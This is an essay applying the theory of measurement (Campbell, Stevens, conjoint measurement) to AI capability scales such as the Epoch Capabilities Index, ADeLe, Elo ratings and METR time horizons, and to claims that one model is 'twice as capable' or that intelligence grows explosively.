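Reese (1943), in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, sets out two laws that Campbell required every measurable property to obey. One of them, the law of order, requires experiments to show that "greater than" is transitive, and that two equal objects compare in the same way with every third object. The Mohs scale of hardness, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which, breaks this law because some minerals that cannot scratch each other differ in whether they can scratch a third. The Mohs numbers also don't measure how much harder one mineral is than another. Later methods showed that hardness differs more between levels 9 and 10 than between levels 1 and 9.

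The law of addition requires a way of combining objects that meets conditions much like those for rods. Campbell called measurement that satisfies both laws fundamental. The combination need not be a bigger object in any ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives Campbell's example of electrical resistance, which adds when resistors are connected in series. Campbell allowed one other kind of measurement, derived measurement, which uses a scientific law to calculate a quantity from others that already have scales, as density is calculated from mass and volume.

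Sensation did not seem measurable by either route. In 1860 the German scientist Gustav Fechner had proposed measuring the strength of a sensation by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a stimulus that a person can detect. He assumed that these differences were all equal steps in sensation and concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. But nobody could check that the steps were equal by laying one sensation of loudness end to end with another.

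The British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee of physicists and psychologists to settle the matter. In its final report of 1940, as Narens and Luce recount, a majority declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible because no suitable joining operation existed. Campbell, a committee member, also rejected derived measurement, arguing that no known regularity of sensation was universal enough to count as a law. Guild, whom Reese considers the most extreme of the critics, wrote that calling Fechner's method measurement "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse". According to the report, new facts might change the members' minds, but no experimental method then in general use could establish such facts.

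Under Campbell's position, an AI system's throughput and its chance of solving a single task with a perfect checker would count as fundamentally measurable, but most of what people call capability could only be ranked.

### Stevens's reply

The committee's targets included a 1938 study of loudness by S. S. Stevens and a colleague. Stevens replied that any consistent assignment of numbers by a rule is measurement. On this view, it matters how far the numbers can change without losing information, but not whether anything adds. The classification into ordinal, interval and ratio scales comes from this reply.

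Stevens also used magnitude estimation, in which listeners give each sound a number in proportion to how loud it seems. The results were orderly. For instance, listeners' numbers for loudness were roughly the product of their numbers for a sound's "volume" (how large it seems) and its "density" (how compact it seems). Stevens thought such regularities were enough to justify a ratio scale.

People's numerical judgments are not enough to establish a ratio scale, because asking for ratios doesn't guarantee that the answers are ratios. Suppose one listener gives three tones the numbers 1, 2 and 4, and another gives them 1, 4 and 16. Both are consistent, and both put the tones in the same order. But the middle tone is twice as loud as the softest by the first listener's numbers, and four times as loud by the second's. Only a model of what the numbers represent could settle which listener is right,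 and Narens and Luce object that Stevens offered none. The same doubt applies when a person or a language model grades an AI system's answers from 1 to 10.

Campbell's requirements for measurement were therefore too strict, and Stevens's were too loose. Later theorists kept Campbell's demand that numbers represent facts established by experiment, but looked for facts other than the results of joining objects.

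### Ordered differences

One alternative is to compare gaps. Towns along a straight road cannot be added together, but the gap from town a to town b and the gap from b to c join to make the gap from a to c. If someone can tell which of any two gaps is larger, the gaps can be given numbers that add. The main condition is that equal gaps must join to make equal gaps. If the gap from a to b equals the gap from d to e, and the gap from b to c equals the gap from e to f, then the gap from a to c must equal the gap from d to f. The towns then have positions on an interval scale, because the comparisons do not fix a starting point.

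Hölder worked out the theory of measuring by gaps in 1901. Narens and Luce observe that it did little to weaken Campbell's influence, since gaps reduce so easily to lengths. The method also requires a way to compare gaps that doesn't already rely on a scale. Subtracting one AI benchmark score from another isn't enough, because that assumes a rise from 40% to 50% equals a rise from 80% to 90%, which is the point in question.

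### Two factors and one order

In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published conjoint measurement, a method that uses only the order of the effects being compared. It applies when two factors jointly produce an effect, as the temperature and pressure of a gas determine its volume, and it measures both factors at once.

As an invented example, take three AI systems and three kinds of task. The table gives the systems' success rates.

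| System | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| B | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| C | 50% | 73% | 88% |

System B does as well on hard tasks as system A does on medium ones, so replacing A with B exactly offsets the change from medium to hard tasks. System C does as well on hard tasks as B does on medium ones, so replacing B with C exactly offsets the same change. The steps from A to B and from B to C are therefore equal. The change in task difficulty serves as a measuring rod for the two steps, so no systems have to be joined.

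The argument depends only on which cells are equal and which are larger, so replacing the percentages 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88 with any other rising numbers would lead to the same conclusion.

Two conditions can fail, and both are open to experiment. Independence requires the systems to come in the same order on every kind of task, and the tasks to come in the same order for every system. A specialist in law and a specialist in mathematics violate it as soon as the tasks include both subjects. The Thomsen condition requires the trade-offs to be consistent with one another. In the table, B on hard tasks equals A on medium ones, and A on easy tasks equals C on hard ones. If a system's number and a task's number add up to determine the result, then

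B + hard = A + medium

A + easy = C + hard

Adding these equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives B + easy = C + medium. This matches the table, where both cells are 73%. If one of those cells had been 80%, no additive numbers could have reproduced the order.

Together with an Archimedean condition and a wide enough range of systems and tasks, these conditions guarantee that both factors can be given numbers that add. The systems' numbers form an interval scale. Narens and Luce explain how closely this resembles measuring length, with the same mathematics as joining rods but no physical joining. Holman showed in 1971 how to define an addition of steps within a single factor, by converting a step between systems into an equivalent step between tasks and back again. That addition is associative exactly when the Thomsen condition holds.

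In the early 1970s, two groups of researchers used such constructions to build scales of loudness, the attribute the committee had disagreed about. The sounds in the left and right ears are natural factors to use, and the listener judges only which pair of sounds is louder overall.

The psychologist Joel Michell defended a position between Campbell's and Stevens's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michell takes numbers to be ratios between quantities, which exist whether or not anyone measures them. An attribute may then have additive structure even if no one has found a way to join the things that have it. But Michell insisted that this is a hypothesis researchers have to test before they treat their scores as measurements, because some attributes may have only an order. Conjoint measurement provides one such test, because data that violate the Thomsen condition count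 against the hypothesis.

### Density and temperature

Two gold bars side by side are no denser than one, so joining objects does not add their densities the way joining rods adds their lengths. Yet it is uncontroversial that lead is about 4.2 times as dense as aluminium.

Suppose we knew only which samples outweigh which. Conjoint measurement would give each substance a number d and each volume a number v, so that the product dv puts all the samples in order of mass. But d²v² puts them in the same order. Using the squared numbers, we would say lead is 17.6 times as dense as aluminium. Narens and Luce call this a log-interval scale, on which numbers can be raised to any positive power as well as multiplied by a constant. They say classical physics is full of such scales, in answer to Stevens's remark in 1959 that apparently nobody had ever used one.

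Physicists settle the power by measuring volume separately. Volumes can be joined, as when two litres of water are poured into one jug, and measuring v in ordinary litres leaves only one choice for d, apart from its unit. This works because joining volumes preserves the trade-off between volume and density. If one litre of lead balances 4.2 litres of aluminium, then two litres of lead balance 8.4. Narens and Luce call this a law of distribution, and without it no single ratio of densities would hold at every volume.

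For trained models, compute corresponds to volume and the training method to the substance. If one method with 1 unit of compute matches another with 8, the law of distribution requires the first with 2 units to match the second with 16. This law failed in the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs, because the LSTM's disadvantage grew as the loss fell. Methods whose scaling laws have the same exponent obey it, and their efficiency is a ratio in the same sense as density.

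Early thermometers measured temperature by the expansion of a liquid, usually mercury, and equal degrees meant equal increases in volume. Liquids expand at different rates, and the ratio between their rates changes with temperature, so thermometers filled with different liquids that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water disagree in between. Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until someone chooses a standard, because "equal intervals of temperature" has no meaning before that choice.

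Measuring ratios of temperature takes more than a good thermometer liquid. The Kelvin scale has ratios because physical laws connect temperature to volumes and amounts of heat, which have ratios of their own. On this scale, which starts from absolute zero, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is about 1.1 times as hot as one at 30. At constant pressure, a thin gas takes up about 1.1 times the volume at the higher temperature, and an ideal heat engine running between the two objects takes in about 1.1 times as much heat as it gives off.

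Both precedents show that an attribute without a joining operation can have a ratio scale. But in each case the ratios came from a law relating the attribute to a quantity that does add, and experiments could have refuted that law.

### Winning odds

Public leaderboards often show people two models' answers to the same request and ask which is better. The usual way to turn these votes into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a positive strength π and assumes that

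chance that a beats b = π_a / (π_a + π_b)

The odds that system a beats system b are then π_a to π_b, the ratio of their strengths. A system twice as strong as another wins, on average, two contests against it for every one it loses. Multiplying all the strengths by the same number doesn't change any prediction, so within the model the strengths are on a ratio scale.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, are the same idea in logarithmic form. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 120 points means odds of about 2 to 1. A system rated 2,000 has odds of more than 300 to 1 of beating one rated 1,000, but it isn't twice as strong, because only differences between ratings matter.

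Win rates can also be used to compare gaps between systems, as the theory of differences requires. Two pairs of systems are equally far apart if the stronger system wins equally often in each pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds also multiply. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then A should beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Anyone with enough votes can check this prediction. A cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A would refute the model.

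Small departures are much harder to detect. An older model, from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, uses the normal distribution instead of Bradley–Terry's logistic curve. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 91%. Detecting that difference takes thousands of votes. The predicted odds differ more when the gaps are larger. If both win rates are 90%, Bradley–Terry puts A's odds of beating C at 81 to 1, and Thurstone's model puts them at about 190 to 1.

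The ratio also depends on what counts as a contest. Suppose A has twice B's strength on single requests, so that it wins two thirds of them. In a best-of-three contest, A wins 20 times out of 27, and its odds rise from 2 to about 2.86. The model cannot fit both kinds of contest exactly. If B also has twice C's strength on single requests, A beats C with odds of 4 to 1 on single requests and about 8.6 to 1 over the best of three. For the model to fit the best-of-three contests, those last odds would have to equal the product of A's odds against B and B's odds against C, which is about 8.2.

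A ratio of strengths therefore has a clear meaning as a prediction of who wins, for a given kind of request, contest and judge. It doesn't show how well two systems would do as a team, or whether the winner could do twice as much work.

### An index from an assumed curve

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a much wider range of systems than any single benchmark can. A benchmark cannot separate two models that both score near 0%, or two that both score near 100%. Epoch AI therefore links about 40 benchmarks through the roughly 200 models that have taken some of them. Each model gets one number for capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. Leaving aside what guessing earns, the expected score follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

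score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

The curve turns scores into intervals. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% is a gain of one unit of capability, and so is going from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95%. A different curve would give different gains for the same scores.

Conjoint measurement could justify these intervals if all benchmarks had the same slope, since capability and difficulty would then trade off as they do in the table of systems and tasks. If the slopes differ, independence fails. Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and another has a difficulty of 0.5 and a slope of 3. A model with a capability of 0 scores 50% on the first and 18% on the second, while a model with a capability of 2 scores 88% and 99%. The second benchmark is harder for the first model but easier for the second model, so a change of benchmark cannot serve as a common unit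 for measuring models' capability.

Data could still contradict the assumed curve. If it is right, the logarithm of a model's odds of success rises in a straight line with C on every benchmark. Plotting each model's log-odds on one benchmark against its log-odds on another should therefore also give a straight line. Epoch AI's main reassurance is instead that the index ranks models and benchmarks plausibly, which supports the order but not the spacing.

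In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman raised a related worry about concepts measured by different operations over different ranges. Length can be measured with a ruler or by timing pulses of light, and Bridgman argued that physicists should check that the two methods agree at the "joint" where they meet. The index has dozens of such joints. Almost no models may score in the middle range on both the easiest and the hardest benchmarks, so the distance between a weak early model and a strong recent one depends on a chain of intermediate benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies capability, and that models can improve on particular benchmarks without improving in general.

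If we accept the curve, we can say how many times larger one difference in capability is than another. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models gained about 0.6 units a year in the data up to November 2025, as large a gain as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The public index uses different units, which an interval scale allows. We still can't say that one model is twice as capable as another, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

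Claims about acceleration also depend on the scale's spacing. Epoch AI proposes watching the index for a sudden speed-up, and in simulations its method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. But when the index value C rises at a constant rate, e^C grows exponentially, and e^C ranks every model identically and predicts every benchmark score equally well. Whether progress is steady or accelerating therefore depends partly on whether C or e^C measures capability.

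### Demand levels from 0 to 5

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* measures AI ability on several scales instead of one. It introduces ADeLe, a set of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. GPT-4o followed written guides to rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

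This ability has an advantage over the Epoch index because it doesn't depend on which other systems took the test. Adding many hard questions would lower a system's average score but leave its ability roughly unchanged.

The researchers want level 6 to represent twice the demand of level 3. They set zero at "no demand" and offer a rule for spacing the levels. Based on education statistics, they estimated that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question of level l, and they extended this to all the scales as a rule of thumb. Under this rule, about one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, and one in 100,000 at level 6.

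If the rule held exactly, equal differences between levels would have a constant meaning, but ratios still would not. Each extra level makes successful people ten times rarer, whereas doubling the level makes them 100 times rarer when going from 2 to 4 and 1,000 times rarer when going from 3 to 6. The zero also depends on the population. If university graduates were ten times as likely as the general public to answer these questions, levels 3 and 6 for the public would be levels 2 and 5 for graduates, and the ratio would change from 2 to 2.5.

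The researchers also suggest that doubling the demand halves the logarithm of the odds of success. This conflicts with their own logistic curves, in which the log odds fall linearly as demand rises and reach zero, a 50% success rate, at the system's ability. Halving a positive number never brings it to zero, so a system that followed the proposed rule would never drop to a 50% success rate and would have no ability in their sense.

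In their experiments, GPT-4o's marks on a sample of 900 question-and-scale pairs agreed well with the consensus of human raters, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The levels also predicted success on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks better than rival methods did. But the main predictor was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that use only whether a level is above or below some threshold. Relabelling levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 10, 11, 50 and 900 would leave its predictions unchanged. Its success is therefore evidence for the order of the levels and the choice of the 18 demands, but not for the spacing between levels. *Nature* published a version of the work in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

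### Difficulty in bits

José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers behind ADeLe, takes a different approach to ratios in *Artificiality's First Exam* (October 2026). Systems taking the test, a successor to the C-test of 1998, must continue sequences. Its unit is the bit, and a sequence's difficulty is based on the work a reference machine needs to continue it.

One sequence cycles through the Michelin star ratings, the basic tastes and the days of the week. The 13 terms shown include only four tastes. Qwen3-14B, the reference machine, failed without help because it returned to "sweet" after the fourth taste, but it succeeded with the hint "5 basic tastes". That hint adds 31.6 bits to the difficulty, based on the probability the model gave it after the 13 terms, where each bit stands for a halving of probability. The model used 1,184 tokens to work out the answer, which adds another 10.2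 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1,184. The difficulty is therefore 41.8 bits, unless an untried hint would give a lower total.

Bits of this kind add because probabilities multiply. The number of bits for two hints in a row is the number for the first plus the number for the second given the first. But this addition combines pieces of text, not the systems being tested. Those systems are measured indirectly, as in ADeLe, where a system's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

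Hernández-Orallo measured the abilities of twelve systems with three reference machines. If the scale is a ratio scale, the abilities measured with one machine should be proportional to those measured with another. The table shows approximate abilities, in bits, for four of the systems.

| System tested | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4-reasoning as reference | Qwen3-8B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
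| GPT-5.6-sol | 160 | 152 | 239 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 143 | 142 | 205 |
| GPT-5 nano | 110 | 107 | 173 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 78 | 121 |
| GPT-5.6-sol relative to Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 times | 1.9 times | 2.0 times |

The correlations between machines were at least 0.985 over all twelve systems. More tellingly, straight lines fitted to the three pairs of results had intercepts of +7, +1 and −3 bits, all compatible with zero, and forcing the lines through zero barely worsened the fit. Abilities were about 1.46 times as large when measured with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needs more bits for the same sequences.

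None of the other three AI scales has a check of this kind, and this one could have failed. Hernández-Orallo nevertheless calls it "just an empirical check" on the possibility of a ratio scale, and notes that it was not one of the paper's research questions. One reason for caution is that two very weak systems have abilities near zero with every machine, which helps keep the lines close to the origin. Without them, the intercepts are still compatible with zero but much less certain. The fitted curves also include artificial data points that assume full success at zero bits, though removing them moved no ability by more than 6 bits with Qwen3-14B. With Qwen3-8B, the hardest usable sequence was 190 bits, so the abilities of 205 and 239 are extrapolations. The three machines are all small language models and may be too similar to reveal an offset.

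If the result holds, GPT-5.6-sol is nearly twice as able as Claude Haiku 4.5 at continuing sequences, measured in bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities that a systematic search might have to try, so a search at 160 bits could take 2⁷³ times as long as one at 87. Changing the reference machine multiplies the bits by 1.46, which raises the search time to the 1.46th power. Search time is therefore on a log-interval scale, as density would be if nobody could measure volume. Hernández-Orallo suggests comparing ability with the logarithm of training and inference compute, which might provide the missing link between ability and a quantity that can be added.

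### Units before theory

Defenders of these scales can point out that useful units have often come before the theory that justified them. Fahrenheit and Celsius devised their scales in the first half of the eighteenth century, and Kelvin proposed an absolute scale only in 1848. If scientists had refused to use thermometers until someone proved that the degrees were equal, they would not have had the measurements on which the theory of heat was built.

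Realists about measurement add that the success of later instruments is hard to explain if the early choices were only conventions. Scientists spoke of making thermometers more accurate, which makes sense only if there was a true temperature for the readings to approach. AI scales may likewise be rough estimates of something real. They already help people choose between systems and predict failures, and neither use requires ratios.

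This is a good argument for building and revising scales, but it doesn't make an early scale's ratios meaningful. Thermometry improved partly because physicists compared instruments that worked in different ways and investigated the differences in their readings.

Such a comparison is possible for AI because ten of the twelve systems that took the sequence test also have scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If both scales measured the same attribute in equal steps, plotting one set of scores against the other would give a straight line, as it does for Celsius and Fahrenheit readings. The correlation is 0.87, and individual systems depart from the line by up to 26 bits. That is more than the 17-bit gap between GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the full range across the ten systems is only about 83 bits. The two scales rank the systems fairly similarly, but the departures are too large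 to show whether equal steps on one scale are equal steps on the other.

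## What "twice as capable" can mean

A scale can rank AI systems correctly without showing how far apart they are. Developers and executives still describe new models as multiples of old ones, and evaluators report how quickly some measure of capability doubles. Some of these claims are about a quantity that other people can check, but in others the speaker never names the quantity being multiplied.

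### Multiples in public claims

In February 2025 Elon Musk called Grok 3, a chatbot from his company xAI, "an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2", according to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025). Musk did not say what had grown tenfold. A month earlier he had written that the model had "10X more compute", according to Tom's Guide's *Grok 3 AI model unveiled with '10x more power' than Grok 2*. Compute is a definite quantity, but it measures what went into the model. With scaling exponents between 0.05 and 0.154, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 11% to 30%.

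When Google announced *Gemini 3.1 Pro* in early 2026, it said the model had "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro". In the sentence before, it reported a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar logic puzzles. The Decoder puts the older model's score at 31.1%, so the score rose by a factor of 2.5. The share of puzzles the model got wrong fell by a factor of 3.0, and its odds of success rose by a factor of 7.5. "More than double" is true of all three measures, but they cover only one set of puzzles, and "reasoning performance" is a much broader phrase.

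Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, predicted in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (2024) that AI would be "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans" within about ten years, but he gave no measure of intelligence. In the same letter, he suggested that such AI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level, though the number of accidents doesn't measure intelligence. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (2026), he predicted that AI will "far surpass human intelligence", without giving a multiple.

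Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a scale that could give meaning to numbers like Son's. They set a question's level at −log p, where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. With base 10, a question that one person in 10,000 can answer is at level 4. If "ten thousand times more intelligent" meant being able to answer such a question, about 800,000 living people would qualify.

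Romero and colleagues treat their levels as a ratio scale. The scale has a real zero, where everyone succeeds, and changing the base of the logarithm doesn't change the ratios between levels. If successes are independent, level 4 is also twice level 2 in a definite sense, because one person in 100 answers each level 2 question and one in 10,000, the success rate at level 4, answers two of them. But someone who can answer one hard question is more likely to answer another, so more than one person in 10,000 would get both right. World population also limits the scale, since a question that only one person on Earth could answer is just below level 10. Nobody has tested the whole world, so a language model estimates p from the results of smaller groups.

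METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the leading models' time horizon, the length of task at which they succeed half the time, as "doubling around every 7 months" from 2019 to 2025. According to Newsroom America, a METR study from November 2026 found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. That factor measures speed rather than task length, and it doesn't require a scale of capability. If a company reaches in six months a level that would otherwise have taken it twelve, the factor is the ratio of the two durations, which is two however anyone numbers the levels. The hard part is estimating how long the work would have taken without AI.

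### Two models at 90% and 95%

Suppose one model has a 90% chance of success on each task in a set and another has a 95% chance. The table compares them in five ways.

| Measure | First model | Second model | Ratio | Question that the ratio answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90% | 95% | 1.06 | How many times as many tasks does the second model complete in one pass? |
| −ln(1 − p) | 2.30 | 3.00 | 1.30 | With a perfect checker, how many attempts by the first model match one by the second? |
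| Success on ten-step chains | 35% | 60% | 1.72 | How many times as often does a ten-step job come out right? |
| Errors | 10% | 5% | 2.0 | How many times as many failures does the first model leave for someone to fix? |
| Odds | 9 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 2.11 | How many times as many successes does the second model have for each failure? |

An office that checks 1,000 forms by hand would correct 100 with the first model and 50 with the second, so the ratio of errors describes its workload. A firm that sells the completed forms has 950 to sell instead of 900, a ratio of 1.06. For jobs made of steps that all have to work, the ratio depends on the number of steps, so an advertiser could get almost any multiple by choosing that number. The ratio is 1.06 for one step, 1.72 for ten and 223 for a hundred, although even the second model completes only 0.6% of the hundred-step jobs.

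All five ratios come from the same two probabilities, and each is the correct answer to a different question, but none is the ratio of capability as such. More tests of the two models on these tasks would give more precise estimates of the probabilities, but would not show that one of the ratios was the real one.

Laying rods end to end gives "twice as long" a definite meaning. Capability can be combined in several ways, and they give different ratios. Suppose one model succeeds with probability p = 0.90 and a second with p = 0.95. Repeated attempts with a perfect checker add −ln(1 − p), which makes the second model 1.30 times as capable as the first. Two solvers who work separately until they agree on a yes-or-no question add their log odds, which gives a ratio of 1.34. Steps in a chain add −ln p, so the first model has an even chance of completing 6.6 steps in a row and the second 13.5,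 a ratio of 2.05. Each of these operations is as orderly as laying rods end to end, so we can't use orderliness to choose between them.

When 90% and 95% are scores on a benchmark of mixed difficulty, the ratios of scores and errors are still correct as counts. But −ln(1 − p) no longer predicts the results of repeated attempts, because repetition gains nothing on tasks that a model never solves. The ratio of errors is also sensitive to mistakes in the answer key and to chance. If the key is wrong for 4% of the tasks, and both models lose those points, their real errors are 6% and 1%, and the ratio is 6 instead of 2. Even with a perfect key and 1,000 tasks, chance alone leaves the ratio uncertain between about 1.4 and 2.8.

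### One version step against all earlier progress

If capability were proportional to METR's time horizons, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Most people would find that hard to believe of an update released two and a half months after the previous one.

The difficulty remains even though the estimates are uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure for Opus 4.6 literally, but any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than it had before. In METR's older estimates, the horizon rose from 114 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1 to 289 for Opus 4.5, and that gain of 175 minutes was also larger than the whole earlier horizon. The larger gap stays larger even if capability matches the horizon only roughly, with a different unit and starting point, because the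 formula capability = m × horizon + c multiplies every gap by the same m. Only a nonlinear rescaling can change the comparison. On a logarithmic scale, the step to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5.

Supporters of time horizons can accept the odd conclusion as true of useful work. A system that can do twelve-hour jobs may be worth far more to employers than one limited to five-hour jobs.

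Whether this holds depends on how long paid jobs are. As a simplification, suppose that a model can do every job shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that jobs range from one minute to 10,000 minutes, about a month of working time. If each extra minute of length accounts for the same amount of paid work, Opus 4.5 could do 2.9% of it and Opus 4.6 could do 7.2%, so the update would add more than everything before it. If each doubling of length accounts for the same amount, the shares would be 62% and 71%, and the update would add about a sixth of what came before. METR chose the tasks in its suite, so we can't use it to determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

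More direct evidence does not show usefulness growing in proportion to horizons. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, AI tools in METR's trials with professional programmers went from slowing them down by about 20% to possibly speeding them up by about 20%. The trials have many caveats, but taken at face value, they imply that output per hour rose by about half while horizons rose fivefold. Usefulness can also grow faster than horizons. Many programmers stopped writing code by hand around the time of Opus 4.5, when horizons were rising at their usual rate.

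Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. This shows that a model can lead an index without being able to take over the job. However, a pass mark can hide a lot of improvement, since a model that has become twice as useful may still fall short of it.

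The kind of work matters even more. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software, partly because models are poor at vision, and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR also found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Useful work includes visual tasks, physical tasks and work that people judge as a whole, so the ratio of two models' software horizons doesn't measure how much more useful one is than the other.

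### When growth is exponential and when it is slowing

How fast progress seems also depends on the choice of scale. The table compares five imagined versions of a model on the same set of tasks.

| Version | Score | Odds of success | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 88.9% | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 94.1% | 16 | 4 |

A graph of the scores shows progress slowing, with gains of 17, 13, 9 and 5 points. A graph of the odds shows exponential growth, and a graph of their logarithm rises in a straight line. All three graphs are correct and use the same data. Real measures differ in the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a roughly steady gain each year on its index, while METR's horizons keep doubling, and the index tracks the logarithm of the horizon fairly closely.

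Any series of improving models will show steady progress if we use each record-setting model's release date as its score, so that a model from mid-2025 gets 2025.5. These scores keep the models in order of capability, and progress on this scale is always exactly one year per year. Ranking models by capability therefore cannot show by itself whether progress is speeding up.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. This is an empirical finding about horizons, but the growth rate depends on the tasks used to measure them. When METR moved to its current suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.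 It has since corrected a mistake in its analysis, which changed the exact figures again.

Agreement between two scales is better evidence of a change of pace if they don't share a fault. Both the Epoch index and METR's horizons began to rise faster around 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. But many of the benchmarks added to the index since then test mathematics, programming and reasoning, and they separate models more sharply than the older ones. Around the same time, the leading models were moving from METR's very short tasks to longer ones, which may also separate models more sharply. Part of the acceleration could therefore come from the tests.

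A few statements about pace hold on any scale used to rate the models. If no new model beats the best old one for a year, progress has stopped for that year. If one company takes six months to get from one level to another and its rival takes twelve months to make the same move, the first company is twice as fast between those levels.

### Proportional gains and an intelligence explosion

A well-known argument about the future of AI relies on proportions of intelligence. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considers what would happen if people built a machine more intelligent than themselves. That machine would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than itself. The new machine could do the same, and so on, until some machine was as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

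The steps might shrink and stop short of that point, so Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence doubles about every seven generations. The thesis would fail if, in Chalmers's example, a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above the starting point.

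Percentage gains in intelligence are meaningful only on a ratio scale. Suppose three generations have intelligence of 100, 110 and 121, so that each gain is 10%. On an interval scale the zero is arbitrary, so we can subtract 50 from every number. The gains then become 20% and about 18%, and growth that was steady appears to be slowing.

A curved rescaling has a larger effect. In the shrinking series, the distance to the final level roughly halves with each generation. If we measured intelligence as one divided by that distance, it would roughly double with each generation, without limit. Both scales rank the machines in the same order, but progress levels off on the first and grows exponentially on the second. Likewise, the scores of the five imagined versions approach 100% while their odds keep doubling.

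Chalmers saw that intelligence might have no agreed measure, so he restated the argument in terms of any capacity that helps its owner create systems with more of it, as long as other abilities we care about rise with it. This version doesn't need a general scale of intelligence, but someone still has to name the capacity and show that it makes sense to speak of twice as much of it.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improvement would run into diminishing returns. Good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, a single slow stage can hold up the whole process, and resources are limited. Chalmers had supported proportionality by comparing what Alan Turing designed with what an average person could have designed. Thorstad replies that such evidence does not show the gains would continue over many generations.

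Some of Thorstad's evidence also depends on the scale. He notes that computing power has grown exponentially while performance in fields such as chess has improved roughly linearly. But chess ratings are logarithms of winning odds, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in those odds. The evidence about ideas is stronger because it concerns things that can be counted. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

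Both sides could test a narrower claim that doesn't require measuring intelligence. Researchers can fix a reference training method, a target result and a stock of hardware, then record how long it takes to halve the compute needed for that result, and then to halve it again. If AI does a growing share of this research and each halving takes less time than the last, improvements are speeding up further improvement, as measured in a quantity that has meaningful ratios. METR's factor of two at Anthropic does not establish this by itself, because a company that doubles its speed once and then stays at that speed reaches every later level in half the time without continuing to accelerate.

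### Why legal thresholds count operations

Lawmakers who want stricter rules for the most capable models need a threshold that companies can tell they have crossed. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

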